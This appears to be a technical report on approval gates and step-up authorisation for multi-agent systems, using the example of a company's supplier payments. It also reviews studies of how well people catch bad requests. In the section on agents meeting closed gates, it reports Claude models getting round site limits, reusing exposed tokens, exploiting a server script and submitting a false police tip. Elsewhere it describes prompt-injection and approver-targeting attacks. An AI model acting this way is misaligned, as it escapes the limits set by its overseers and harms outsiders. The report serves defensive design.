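Some pairs of actions are dangerous only in combination. The mail agent may read an email, and the finance agent may change an account number, but the change should wait if it follows from the email. SEAgent, which *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* introduced in January 2026, enforces rules of this kind. As the agents work, it draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an edge for each message or result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. A rule for the example company might look like this:

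```
Goal  ask
Path  tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule  A.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity == "HIGH"
```

The rule applies when output from any tool with unvetted content, such as the mailbox, has led to a call to any highly sensitive tool, such as the one that changes bank details. The asterisk matches anything between them, so the rule still applies if the request has passed through another agent. "Ask" holds the call for a person's approval, and a rule can instead specify "allow" or "deny".

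On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, 39 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second collection, including those in which the instructions came from a poisoned database. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds.

These results depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The researchers wrote the rules to match the kinds of attack in the tests. The only evidence on attacks through a second agent, which matter most here, is one worked example in which a malicious search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door and SEAgent blocks the call. A larger test with several agents ran with labels and rules switched off, and measured only speed, cost and completed tasks.

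SEAgent raised only two false alarms on a separate set of ordinary tasks. In both, an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove the protection. The example company would face the same choice every day, because its agents' job is to read text from outsiders and act on it. A rule that denied every such action would stop the company from paying its suppliers. A workable rule would require a person's approval only for changes to bank details and for payments that don't match a record.

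Three features of SEAgent would need care in the example company:

- It allows any call that matches no rule, so a new tool without a label could pass unnoticed. For the accounts system, the default should be to hold the call.
- A person who receives a question can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. If Ben did this once for a genuine change of bank details, later forgeries that took the same route would pass.
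- It clears the graph after each round of work, and its labels don't change while the agents run. When the finance agent reads last week's report, the graph would probably start at the shared folder and not at Ana, so the company would have to label the whole folder as unvetted.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that needs no graph. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for instance with human approval.

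Meta's rule can mislead a company that applies it to one agent at a time. The mail agent reads strangers' emails and sends replies, but it has no credential for the accounts system. The finance agent has sensitive access and can change records, but it never reads the mailbox. If the company trusts requests between its own agents, it could conclude that each has only two properties, although the chain has all three. The company should count the properties of the whole task instead. The invoice-status program could then keep most of the mailbox job within Meta's limit, because the mail agent would get almost no sensitive data.

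### What official and professional guidance asks for

None of the main guidance documents would give the company a finished table of actions that need approval. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on 1 May. As CyberScoop reports, the guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, but it leaves the system's designers to choose those actions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues' draft on agent identity for NIST is at an earlier stage. They ask for comments on how to link an agent's identity to a person's for approvals, and they don't prescribe which actions need approval.

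Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI comes closest to listing the actions that need approval. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletion and sending messages. It also recommends that a person review unusual behaviour. These recommendations largely agree with the tests of reversibility, value and effect on outsiders, but the company would still have to distinguish a routine reply to a supplier from an email full of ledger data.

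Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, but its purpose is to ensure that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. This includes being able to override an output or stop the system, and being aware that they may trust it too much. The article requires something like an approval only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two people must separately confirm an identification. Paying suppliers is not among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so the article would not normally require the example company to put an approval gate anywhere.

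OWASP's top ten for agentic applications lists threats, including abuse of identity and privilege, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. It recommends human approval for some high-impact actions but also treats the approver as a possible target.

The documents agree most clearly that payments and other high-impact actions need a person's approval. They offer much less guidance on changes that look minor at the time, such as adding a caller to an agent. The company's own diagram is more useful for judging these changes because it shows which paths each one would open.

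### When an agent meets a closed gate

An agent that can't complete a task one way may try another. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The report collected incidents from tests and internal use, so it doesn't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction, but it does show that blocking one route may not stop an agent.

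Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of addresses in some of Anthropic's tools for fetching web pages. The limit was there partly to block attacks. The article also reports that Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's map sends to every browser. It used them to query the map's server directly and obtain public data that normally costs money.

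The finance agent might do something similar without any attacker. Suppose its task is to pay Supplier 114 at a new account, and a gate holds the change of bank details for approval. If the payment tool accepts an account number, the agent could send the money straight to the new account without changing the supplier's record. The gate should therefore cover every tool call that could send money to an unconfirmed account, whatever the tool's name. A gate in the accounts system would also stop an agent that found a copy of the finance credential and bypassed its usual tools.

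Instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for an approval gate. In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form that falsely claimed to come from a possible witness. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Because a list of forbidden actions permits everything else, it is safer to list the permitted actions that affect outsiders and require approval for any others that do.

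The agent would probably have passed Meta's test too, since it read untrusted pages and could submit forms but apparently needed no sensitive access. Meta designed the test to guard against prompt injection, and there is no sign of prompt injection in this case. The harm came from a false statement to the police, which a rule about access to data would not address.

In a different test, Haiku 4.5 did have instructions to stop before the final submission. It still submitted several forms because it expected another confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports. An agent may be unable to identify which click is the last reversible step. The software that carries out the action has that information, which is another reason to put the gate there.

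Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It also tested new blocking tools, which stopped all of the reported cases, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A tool that blocks known workarounds may still miss a new one. Anthropic said that training might not be enough and that agents need several layers of safeguards.

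Ending the task and alerting a person would suit the example company better than simply refusing a payment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a gate refuses a payment and the finance agent then tries another way to pay the same account, the company's software should likewise end the task and alert Ben, because a third attempt might succeed.

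The company can find some workarounds before an agent does. It can mark every gated edge as closed and rerun the path search to find paths that still reach a payment or a supplier's bank details. The search won't find a flaw that is missing from the graph. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a vulnerable script on the server, and used it to run commands and finish its calculations.

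## How an approval or step-up request works

When a gate holds a payment, software has to ask Ben for a decision, prove to the accounts system that he made it, and make sure it applies only to the payment he saw. Several protocols handle parts of this. People use "step-up" for at least three different requests, so a company that buys software with "step-up support" may find that the software never asks anyone about the payment itself.

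### More scope, a fresh sign-in, or consent to one payment

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 version) describes how an agent asks for more scope. Suppose the finance agent reaches the accounts system through an MCP server. Its token only permits reading the ledger, but it tries to release a payment. The server refuses with the web error code 403, the label `insufficient_scope` and a list of the scopes that a payment needs. The agent's software adds these to the scopes it requested earlier, asks the authorisation server for a token that covers them all, and repeats the call. The software should stop retrying after a few failed attempts.

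If a person has to consent, they consent to a whole category of actions, such as releasing payments. The new token then works for any payment to any supplier until it expires. The specification also lets software acting on its own behalf request the wider token, so there may be no person involved.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), an IETF standard also known as RFC 9470, covers a different request, in which a person has to sign in again. The server refuses the agent's request with the code 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can list acceptable ways to sign in (`acr_values`) and the maximum number of seconds allowed since the person last signed in (`max_age`). The new token records when and how the person signed in. Renewing a token doesn't change that time, so an agent can't make a morning sign-in look recent by renewing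 its token in the afternoon.

A fresh sign-in shows that somebody is there, but not what that person agreed to. It also doesn't help with the mailbox job, because no person started it and there is no earlier sign-in to refresh.

*MCP* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, warns against confusing a request for a fresh sign-in with a request for more scope. If an agent responds to an old sign-in by asking for more scope, it gains rights when there is reason to think nobody is watching. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not include RFC 9470 in its list of supported standards, so an MCP server has no standard way to ask for a fresh sign-in.

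A request for consent to one payment has to describe that payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose. Its main example is a transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A" at a stated bank account. The authorisation server asks the person to consent to these details and passes the approved version to the system that makes the payment. The server must reject any request that contains a field it doesn't recognise.

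| Request | Refusal that triggers it | What a positive answer establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scope | 403, `insufficient_scope` | The agent may release payments | Which payments, and whether a person agreed |
| Fresh sign-in | 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` | A person signed in recently by an accepted method | What that person wanted |
| Consent to one payment | No agreed standard yet | A person agreed to this amount and this account | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |

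### Asking Ben on his phone

Ben can approve a request away from the computer where the agents run. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how software can request a person's approval on a separate device. In one of its examples, a customer uses a smartphone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. The software sends its request directly to the authorisation server and receives a reference number. It can then check repeatedly for the result, wait for a notice that the result is ready, or have the server send it.

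A basic CIBA request may show Ben very little. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, the documentation for one commercial service, lists an eight-character limit for the message on his screen, which is enough for "INV-2231" but not for a payee and an amount. RFC 9396 allows a CIBA request to include full payment details, and Debian's *back_channel_login.py*, a file from a programming library for the sign-in service Auth0, accepts them as input.

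European law already ties each confirmation in online banking to a specific payment. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment provider that applies the law's strict sign-in rules, called *strong customer authentication*, must show the payer the amount and the payee. The confirmation code must be specific to both, and the provider may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee. The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*.

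The rule applies to banks and other payment providers, so it doesn't govern approvals inside the company's own accounts system. The bank might not ask Ben for a code either. The regulation covers companies as payers, but authorities can exempt dedicated corporate payment processes that are equally secure. The company should apply the same principle in its own software instead of relying on the bank.

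Ben might prefer to approve the day's 20 payments together. For a batch, the European Banking Authority cites a provision that ties the code to the total amount and the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the authority pointed out that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. An agent could also move 5,000 euros from one supplier's payment to another's without changing the total or the list of payees, so the company should tie Ben's approval to every line of the batch.

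### One payment, message by message

Suppose an invoice for 8,400 euros arrives by email from Supplier 114, with an account number that doesn't match the supplier's record. The supplier has changed banks, but nobody at the company knows this yet. The company lets the mailbox job request payments but not release them.

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that closely fits this case. In the steps below, the accounts system is the enforcement point, and the "job software" is the program that runs the mailbox job and communicates with the authorisation server.

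1. The finance agent asks the accounts system to pay 8,400 euros to the new account. The agent's software attaches the delegation chain and the email's reference number.
2. The accounts system finds that the account number is not in the supplier's record. It stores the request, pays nothing and returns a signed *challenge*. The challenge contains the payment details, a unique transaction number, the identity of the requesting agent and an expiry time.
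3. The finance agent's software passes the challenge to the mail agent's software, which passes it to the job software. Neither may change it.
4. The job software checks the signature and submits the challenge to the authorisation server.
5. The authorisation server also checks the challenge, selects Ben under the company's policy and sends the request to his phone. Meanwhile, the job software asks for the result every few seconds.
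6. Ben reads the request. He calls the supplier on the number in the company's records, and the supplier confirms the new account.
7. Ben approves with a *passkey*, a private key that his phone uses only after he unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN.
8. The authorisation server issues a token that permits only this payment, contains the transaction number and expires after two minutes.
9. The token travels back to the finance agent's software, which repeats the original call.
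10. The accounts system compares the call with the token and the stored request, marks the transaction number as used and releases the payment.

In step 6, Ben's screen might look like this:

```
Pay:          8,400.00 euros
To:           Supplier 114
Account:      DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
Warning:      account is not in the supplier's record
For:          invoice 2231
Origin:       email 88213, outside sender
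Requested by: mailbox job -> mail agent -> finance agent
Answer by:    today, 17:00

[ Refuse ]    [ Approve with passkey ]
```

The payment details on the screen must come from the signed challenge. Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the authorisation server from basing its decision on an agent's description, because a deceived agent might write that the supplier has already confirmed the change.

The "Origin" line is less reliable than the others because the accounts system got the email's number from the finance agent's software. The accounts system's signature shows that nobody has altered the challenge since step 2, but it doesn't show that the number was correct. The agent's software should take the number from its own log, never from text that the model wrote.

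The company also has to choose the payment fields carefully. The sample payment in the draft includes an amount and the payee's name but not the payee's account number. If the company copied the sample, Ben would approve a payment to "Supplier 114", and the agent could still choose which account received the money. The example in RFC 9396 includes the payee's account.

### If the payment changes after approval

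Suppose a planted instruction makes the finance agent change the account number between steps 8 and 9. The accounts system refuses the payment because the number differs from the one in the token. If the approval recorded only that Ben had allowed the finance agent to make a payment, the altered payment would go through. WorkOS recommends tying each approval to a hash of the tool's inputs, which is a short code that changes if any input does.

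Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to compare two sets of authorisation details, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. For a payment, the accounts system can require an exact match.

An exact match is not enough if the inputs refer to something that can change. Suppose the finance agent asks to pay invoice 2231 "to the account on file", Ben approves, and someone then changes the account on file. The request still matches what Ben approved, but the money goes to a different account. The accounts system should look up the account number before it creates the challenge, and pay only that account.

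The details could also change before Ben receives them. RFC 9396 points out that a request sent through a web browser can be tampered with or swapped. To prevent this, it says to sign the request or send it directly to the authorisation server.

Rosomakho and colleagues recommend single use for high-impact actions but do not require it. Without single use, the finance agent could pay the same invoice several times within the two minutes. But single use also complicates retries. If the connection fails just after step 10, the finance agent can't tell whether the payment went out and will probably try again. When the accounts system receives a transaction number it has already used, it should return the original result and not pay again.

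### If an agent can press the button

Ben's approval proves little if an agent can give it for him. For example, a company might email him a link that approves the payment when opened, and later connect an agent to his mailbox. An agent that controls his web browser could also click "Approve" in a session where he is already signed in.

Short numeric codes have a related weakness. *Agent Native Authorization* (Besozzi, 2026), a draft on how agents should handle step-up requests, includes examples with passkeys and with TOTP, the six-digit codes that an authenticator app generates. The app computes each code from a secret and the current time, so the code is the same whatever Ben is approving. If he types it into a chat with an agent, the agent could use it for a different payment.

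With a passkey, the authorisation server can send Ben's phone a value computed from the payment details, and the phone signs that value. The signature is then useless for any other payment. The key should be on a device that no agent controls and should require a fingerprint or PIN every time. A passkey stored in a password manager on the agent's computer might not meet either condition.

The server also has to check who opens an approval page. In MCP's URL mode elicitation, a server pauses a tool call and sends the user to a web page. WorkOS retells an attack from the specification in which Alice starts a request and gains access to Bob's account by tricking him into completing it. The specification therefore requires the server to verify who opened the link. In the example company, a request meant for Ben should fail if Ana opens it, even though both work there.

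### Whom to ask

The person who started a task is often the wrong person to approve a payment. Ana is only allowed to read the ledger, so her consent would add nothing, and no person started the mailbox job. Under CIBA, the software that requests approval has to identify the person to ask. An attacker who took over that software could name someone careless or someone involved in the fraud, so the authorisation server would have to check that the named person is allowed to approve payments.

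Rosomakho and colleagues instead let the authorisation server choose the approver. It can select the person who started the task, another owner of the data or money, a manager or an automatic policy. In their draft, they also tell the server to consider which agent made the request.

The company's policy should also prevent Ben from approving a payment that he caused through the report agent. He is the only finance manager, so the company would need to appoint a deputy with the same right to approve payments. The agents should not influence whether Ben or the deputy receives a request.

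### Getting the request back through the chain

In the payment example, the challenge passes through the software of two agents before it reaches the authorisation server. Rosomakho and colleagues allow any number of agents in between, provided that each passes the challenge on unchanged. They recommend putting the challenge in a separate field so that software doesn't treat it as ordinary text for the model. An agent in the chain can still lose or delay the challenge, but then the company doesn't pay.

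The accounts system may send a challenge only to calling software known to support challenges. An agent's software declares this support in each request, and must not do so unless it can pass the challenge to software that reaches an authorisation server. If any agent in the chain doesn't support the protocol, the accounts system should refuse the payment outright.

Within one company, it is simpler for the accounts system to send its challenge straight to the authorisation server and tell the finance agent only that the payment is pending. In IETF's *AAuth* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, the standard reply for this is the web status code 202 ("Accepted") with an address where the agent can check for the result. The longer route is more useful when the agents and the accounts system belong to different companies and only the caller's side can reach the approver.

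Under A2A, the finance agent can pause its task as "auth-required" or "input-required", and the mail agent can then pause its own task in the same way. "Input-required" is risky for approvals because the answer is an ordinary message from the caller, so the mail agent's model could generate "Yes, approved" without asking a person. The finance agent's software should treat such a message as information and wait for the token.

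Agent frameworks have similar pauses. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can interrupt an agent, save its state and resume it later with a person's answer. The interrupted step then runs again from its beginning, so if the agent had already sent an email in that step, it will send it again. Rosomakho and colleagues note that the system holding the money may not be able to see or verify a confirmation given inside a framework. Any program that can resume the agent could supply the answer instead of a person.

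### When nobody answers

If Ben doesn't answer, the payment should not go ahead. Under the proposed protocol, the job software receives the error `expired_token` if time runs out and `access_denied` if he refuses. After an expiry, it may be reasonable to ask again during working hours, but after a refusal the agents should stop trying to pay that invoice.

Existing services are designed for quick answers. Ping Identity's time limit is 120 seconds by default and 300 at most, and Auth0's default is 300 seconds. This suits a customer at a shop's terminal, but Ben needs time to call the supplier. If the mailbox job sent a request at 2.13 a.m. and repeated it every five minutes, he would have about 70 notifications by 8 a.m. and might approve one just to stop them.

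The company should therefore set separate time limits for the approval request and the token that follows approval. A request can wait in a queue for two or three days, since most invoices aren't due immediately, while the token lasts two minutes. Rosomakho and colleagues' protocol allows this because it has separate expiry times for the challenge, the pending request and the token. If Ben hasn't answered by a set time, the server can ask his deputy and withdraw the request from Ben's phone so that they don't both approve it.

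After two days, someone may have paid the invoice by hand, cancelled the mailbox job or corrected the supplier's record. The agent's earlier token will have expired, and the model may no longer have the original conversation. Before paying, the accounts system should check again that the invoice is unpaid, that nobody has cancelled the task and that the payment fits the daily limit.

Under the proposed protocol, the finance agent then repeats its call. For long waits, it would be safer for the accounts system to carry out the request it stored in step 2 and report the result to the agent. No model would have to reconstruct the payment, and the agent could not change it.

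In A2A, a failed or cancelled task can't restart, so if the finance agent ends the task before Ben answers, his approval needs a new task. The company can link the two tasks through the transaction number.

### Signed mandates and delegation receipts

Evidence of Ben's approval may matter months later, for example if the supplier says it never received the money. In the example payment, that evidence is in the logs of the authorisation server and the accounts system, both of which the company controls. Some newer proposals include a signed record that an outsider can check.

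Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for agents that shop on a person's behalf. It uses signed records called *mandates*. A cart mandate records the person's consent to particular goods at a particular price when they are present. If they will be absent, they can use an intent mandate to set conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved. The cart mandate is close to Ben's approval of one payment, while the intent mandate is more like a template for a recurring job and leaves the agent some choice.

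*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes signed receipts for agents in general. Before an agent starts, the user signs a list of permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. The software then publishes the receipt to a log that accepts new entries but no changes. If the operator later changes the instructions, anyone can detect this by recomputing the hash. An optional hash of the tool definitions would also reveal whether the finance agent's input had been changed from an invoice number to free text.

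A lead agent can issue a receipt to another agent, but only within the limits of its own receipt. The protocol's closest equivalent to Ben's approval is a "micro-receipt", which covers a single action outside the original limits. However, a receipt describes each action only by an operation and a resource. It has no standard field for an amount or a bank account, so the company would have to define one and make sure its accounts system enforced it.

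Nelson is mainly concerned that a user may not trust the business that runs the agent. The invented company runs its own agents, so it needs this protection less, though an auditor might value a record that the finance department can't rewrite. Nelson's company, Authproof, sells a hosted version of the protocol. A receipt with Ben's signature would prove that he approved the payment, but it wouldn't show that he had called the supplier first.

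### How settled the drafts are

RFC 9470 and RFC 9396 are published IETF standards, and CIBA is a final specification from the OpenID Foundation. The documents that would connect them for agents are much less settled. An internet draft expires after six months unless someone renews it.

The accounts system has no standard way to reply that a payment needs its own consent. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) suggested a 403 refusal that lists the missing details, such as the amount and the payee's account. Lombardo (2026) explained two difficulties with this on the IETF's mailing list. There were too many possible kinds of challenge to define neatly, and the details couldn't go in the body of the reply because MCP uses it for its own messages. Lombardo thought that Rosomakho and colleagues had made the first problem easier by covering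 only single transactions.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) includes a version of the same idea, with an error code for missing details and an optional reply that the agent's software can copy into its next request. Copying the reply would be convenient, but the request would still need an approver and a signature.

Two other drafts concern the information around an approval. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) specifies a token that carries the identities of the user and the software through a chain of calls inside one organisation. The authorisation server could use it to show Ben where a request came from. The other draft, AAuth, would replace much more of the existing machinery and put a signature on every request. McGuinness reports in *AAuth now has a mission layer* that AAuth has also gained a procedure for approving a whole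 task, or "mission", in advance.

| Draft | What it would add | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosomakho and colleagues | Consent to one transaction, from an approver the server selects | First version, June 2026; expires 27 December |
| Lombardo and colleagues | A refusal that lists missing details | Expired 1 January 2026 |
| Zehavi | An error code for missing details | Revised June 2026 |
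| Besozzi | Step-up requests that agents can handle during a task | April version expired 5 October |
| Nelson | Signed delegation receipts | Expires 15 December |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | User and software identities along the chain | Version 11, July 2026; expires 31 January 2027 |
| AAuth-Protocol | A separate protocol for agents, with delayed replies | Revised August 2026 |

Only the transaction tokens draft belongs to the IETF's OAuth working group. The others are individual proposals, and some may never become standards. The company doesn't need to wait for them if it controls both its accounts system and its authorisation server. It can store the held payment, send Ben the details through CIBA and issue a single-use token with the fields from RFC 9396. If it connects to another company's agents, the two companies will have to agree on a challenge format themselves.

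## How reliably human reviewers catch bad requests

A signed approval can prove that Ben agreed to one particular payment, but not that he would have refused a bad one. Researchers have begun to measure how well people catch bad requests, mostly by studying programmers who supervise coding agents. Nobody appears to have measured this for requests that reach a person through a chain of agents.

### How often people approve

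Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. A more worrying sign is that, by Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, identifies such permanent permissions as the most common remedy for fatigue and the worst for long-term security, since each click adds to what the agent may do without asking.

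In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they suggest.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often an approval request prevented one.

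### What people miss when researchers plant an error

For the test reported in its August post, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so Ben might catch more bad requests when his company's money is at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check.

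Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

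Some tasks contained an obvious failure instead, which made the programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the programmers were checking finished work rather than approving actions.

In an experiment with 303 people, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, secretly manipulated the agents that participants were using, for example with hidden text in a job applicant's CV. With only a notice at the start, participants spotted something odd 8.6 per cent of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25 per cent. Technical specialists did slightly worse than everyone else. The participants were trying to finish a task and nobody had asked them to look for attacks, so their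 job differed from Ben's.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. Another group, who wrote standing rules in advance, blocked only about 40 per cent but felt as much in control as the other participants. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

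In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers caught between 45 and 76 per cent of the bad requests, depending on what the screen showed.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
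| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in finished code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Li and colleagues, notice at the start only | A manipulated agent | Every task | 8.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action outside the task | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A request that broke a restriction | 6 of 12 requests | 45–76% |

The two studies with the best results showed people a bad request every few minutes and asked them only to judge requests. Ben might go months without receiving a forged request. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity lowers the catch rate, but it would be unwise to assume that he will catch 60 per cent of forged requests.

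A chain of agents probably makes bad requests harder to catch. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that users can't really see what sub-agents are doing or which instructions they follow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewer fatigue and warns that one reviewer cannot serve many agents, but it leaves systems with several agents to future work.

### What 10,000 reviews achieve

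In a hypothetical example, agents make 10,000 requests, ten of which are bad, and one person reviews them all. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the bad requests, four get through. At 30 seconds per request, the review takes about 83 hours.

Now suppose that only the 200 requests with the most serious consequences need approval, and that eight of the ten bad requests are among them. Ben spends five minutes on each, telephones suppliers when necessary, and catches 90 per cent. He stops 7.2 bad requests on average. The remaining 2.8 include the two that never reached him. In general, if B is the number of bad requests, s the share that reach the reviewer and c the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that get through is

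B × (1 − s × c)

| Arrangement | Reviews | Hours | Bad requests stopped | Bad requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, catch 60% | 10,000 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Review everything, catch 13.6% | 10,000 | 83 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Review 200, catch 90% | 200 | 17 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Review 200, still catch 60% | 200 | 17 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

In the last row, Ben spends more time on each request but gets no better at judging them, so the smaller workload lets more bad requests through. Only eight of the ten bad requests reach him, and he has to catch more than 75 per cent of those to beat the first arrangement. The company may still prefer the shorter queue because, if it has sorted its actions correctly, the two requests that bypass him should do less damage.

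Reviewers also refuse harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 8 and 14 per cent of them. At a refusal rate of 10 per cent, Ben would wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests if he reviewed everything, but only about 19 if he reviewed 200.

### What a reviewer needs to see

In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

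| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information. The researchers are less sure that stating the consequence helped, since their estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Stating it made no difference when the violation depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either of the last two screens. A supplier's email that passes through two agents is such a case.

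Ben's approval screen already shows the exact payment, the source email and a warning about the account. It should also quote the limits of the mailbox job and state the combined effect, for instance that the money would go to an account known only from an outside email. Li and colleagues conclude that warnings should interrupt people and make checking easy, so the screen could include the supplier's telephone number from the company's own records.

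The text of a request may not show what the request will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command to clean and rebuild a program. The project's settings determine what "clean" removes, so the same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Similarly, a request to "pay the account on file" doesn't show which account will be paid.

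The requesting agent's summary is weak evidence that a request is safe, because a deceived mail agent may honestly report a forged change as a routine update. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a model can give a calm explanation for a dangerous command, and recommends putting the system's own reason for the request above the agent's words.

Attackers can also target the approval itself, by influencing what the reviewer reads or by overwhelming the reviewer with requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of bad requests when the agent wrote the description, and 98 per cent when trusted software generated it from the actual tool call. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The study did not test people, so human reviewers may not improve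 by the same amount.

A display that helps people find errors faster can also make them overconfident, as one design did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues. The company should therefore test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors, comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. To plant an error, the company could occasionally send Ben a forged change of bank details that the accounts system would never carry out. One test a year would probably do little, since alertness faded after a single correct task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

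### A second approver

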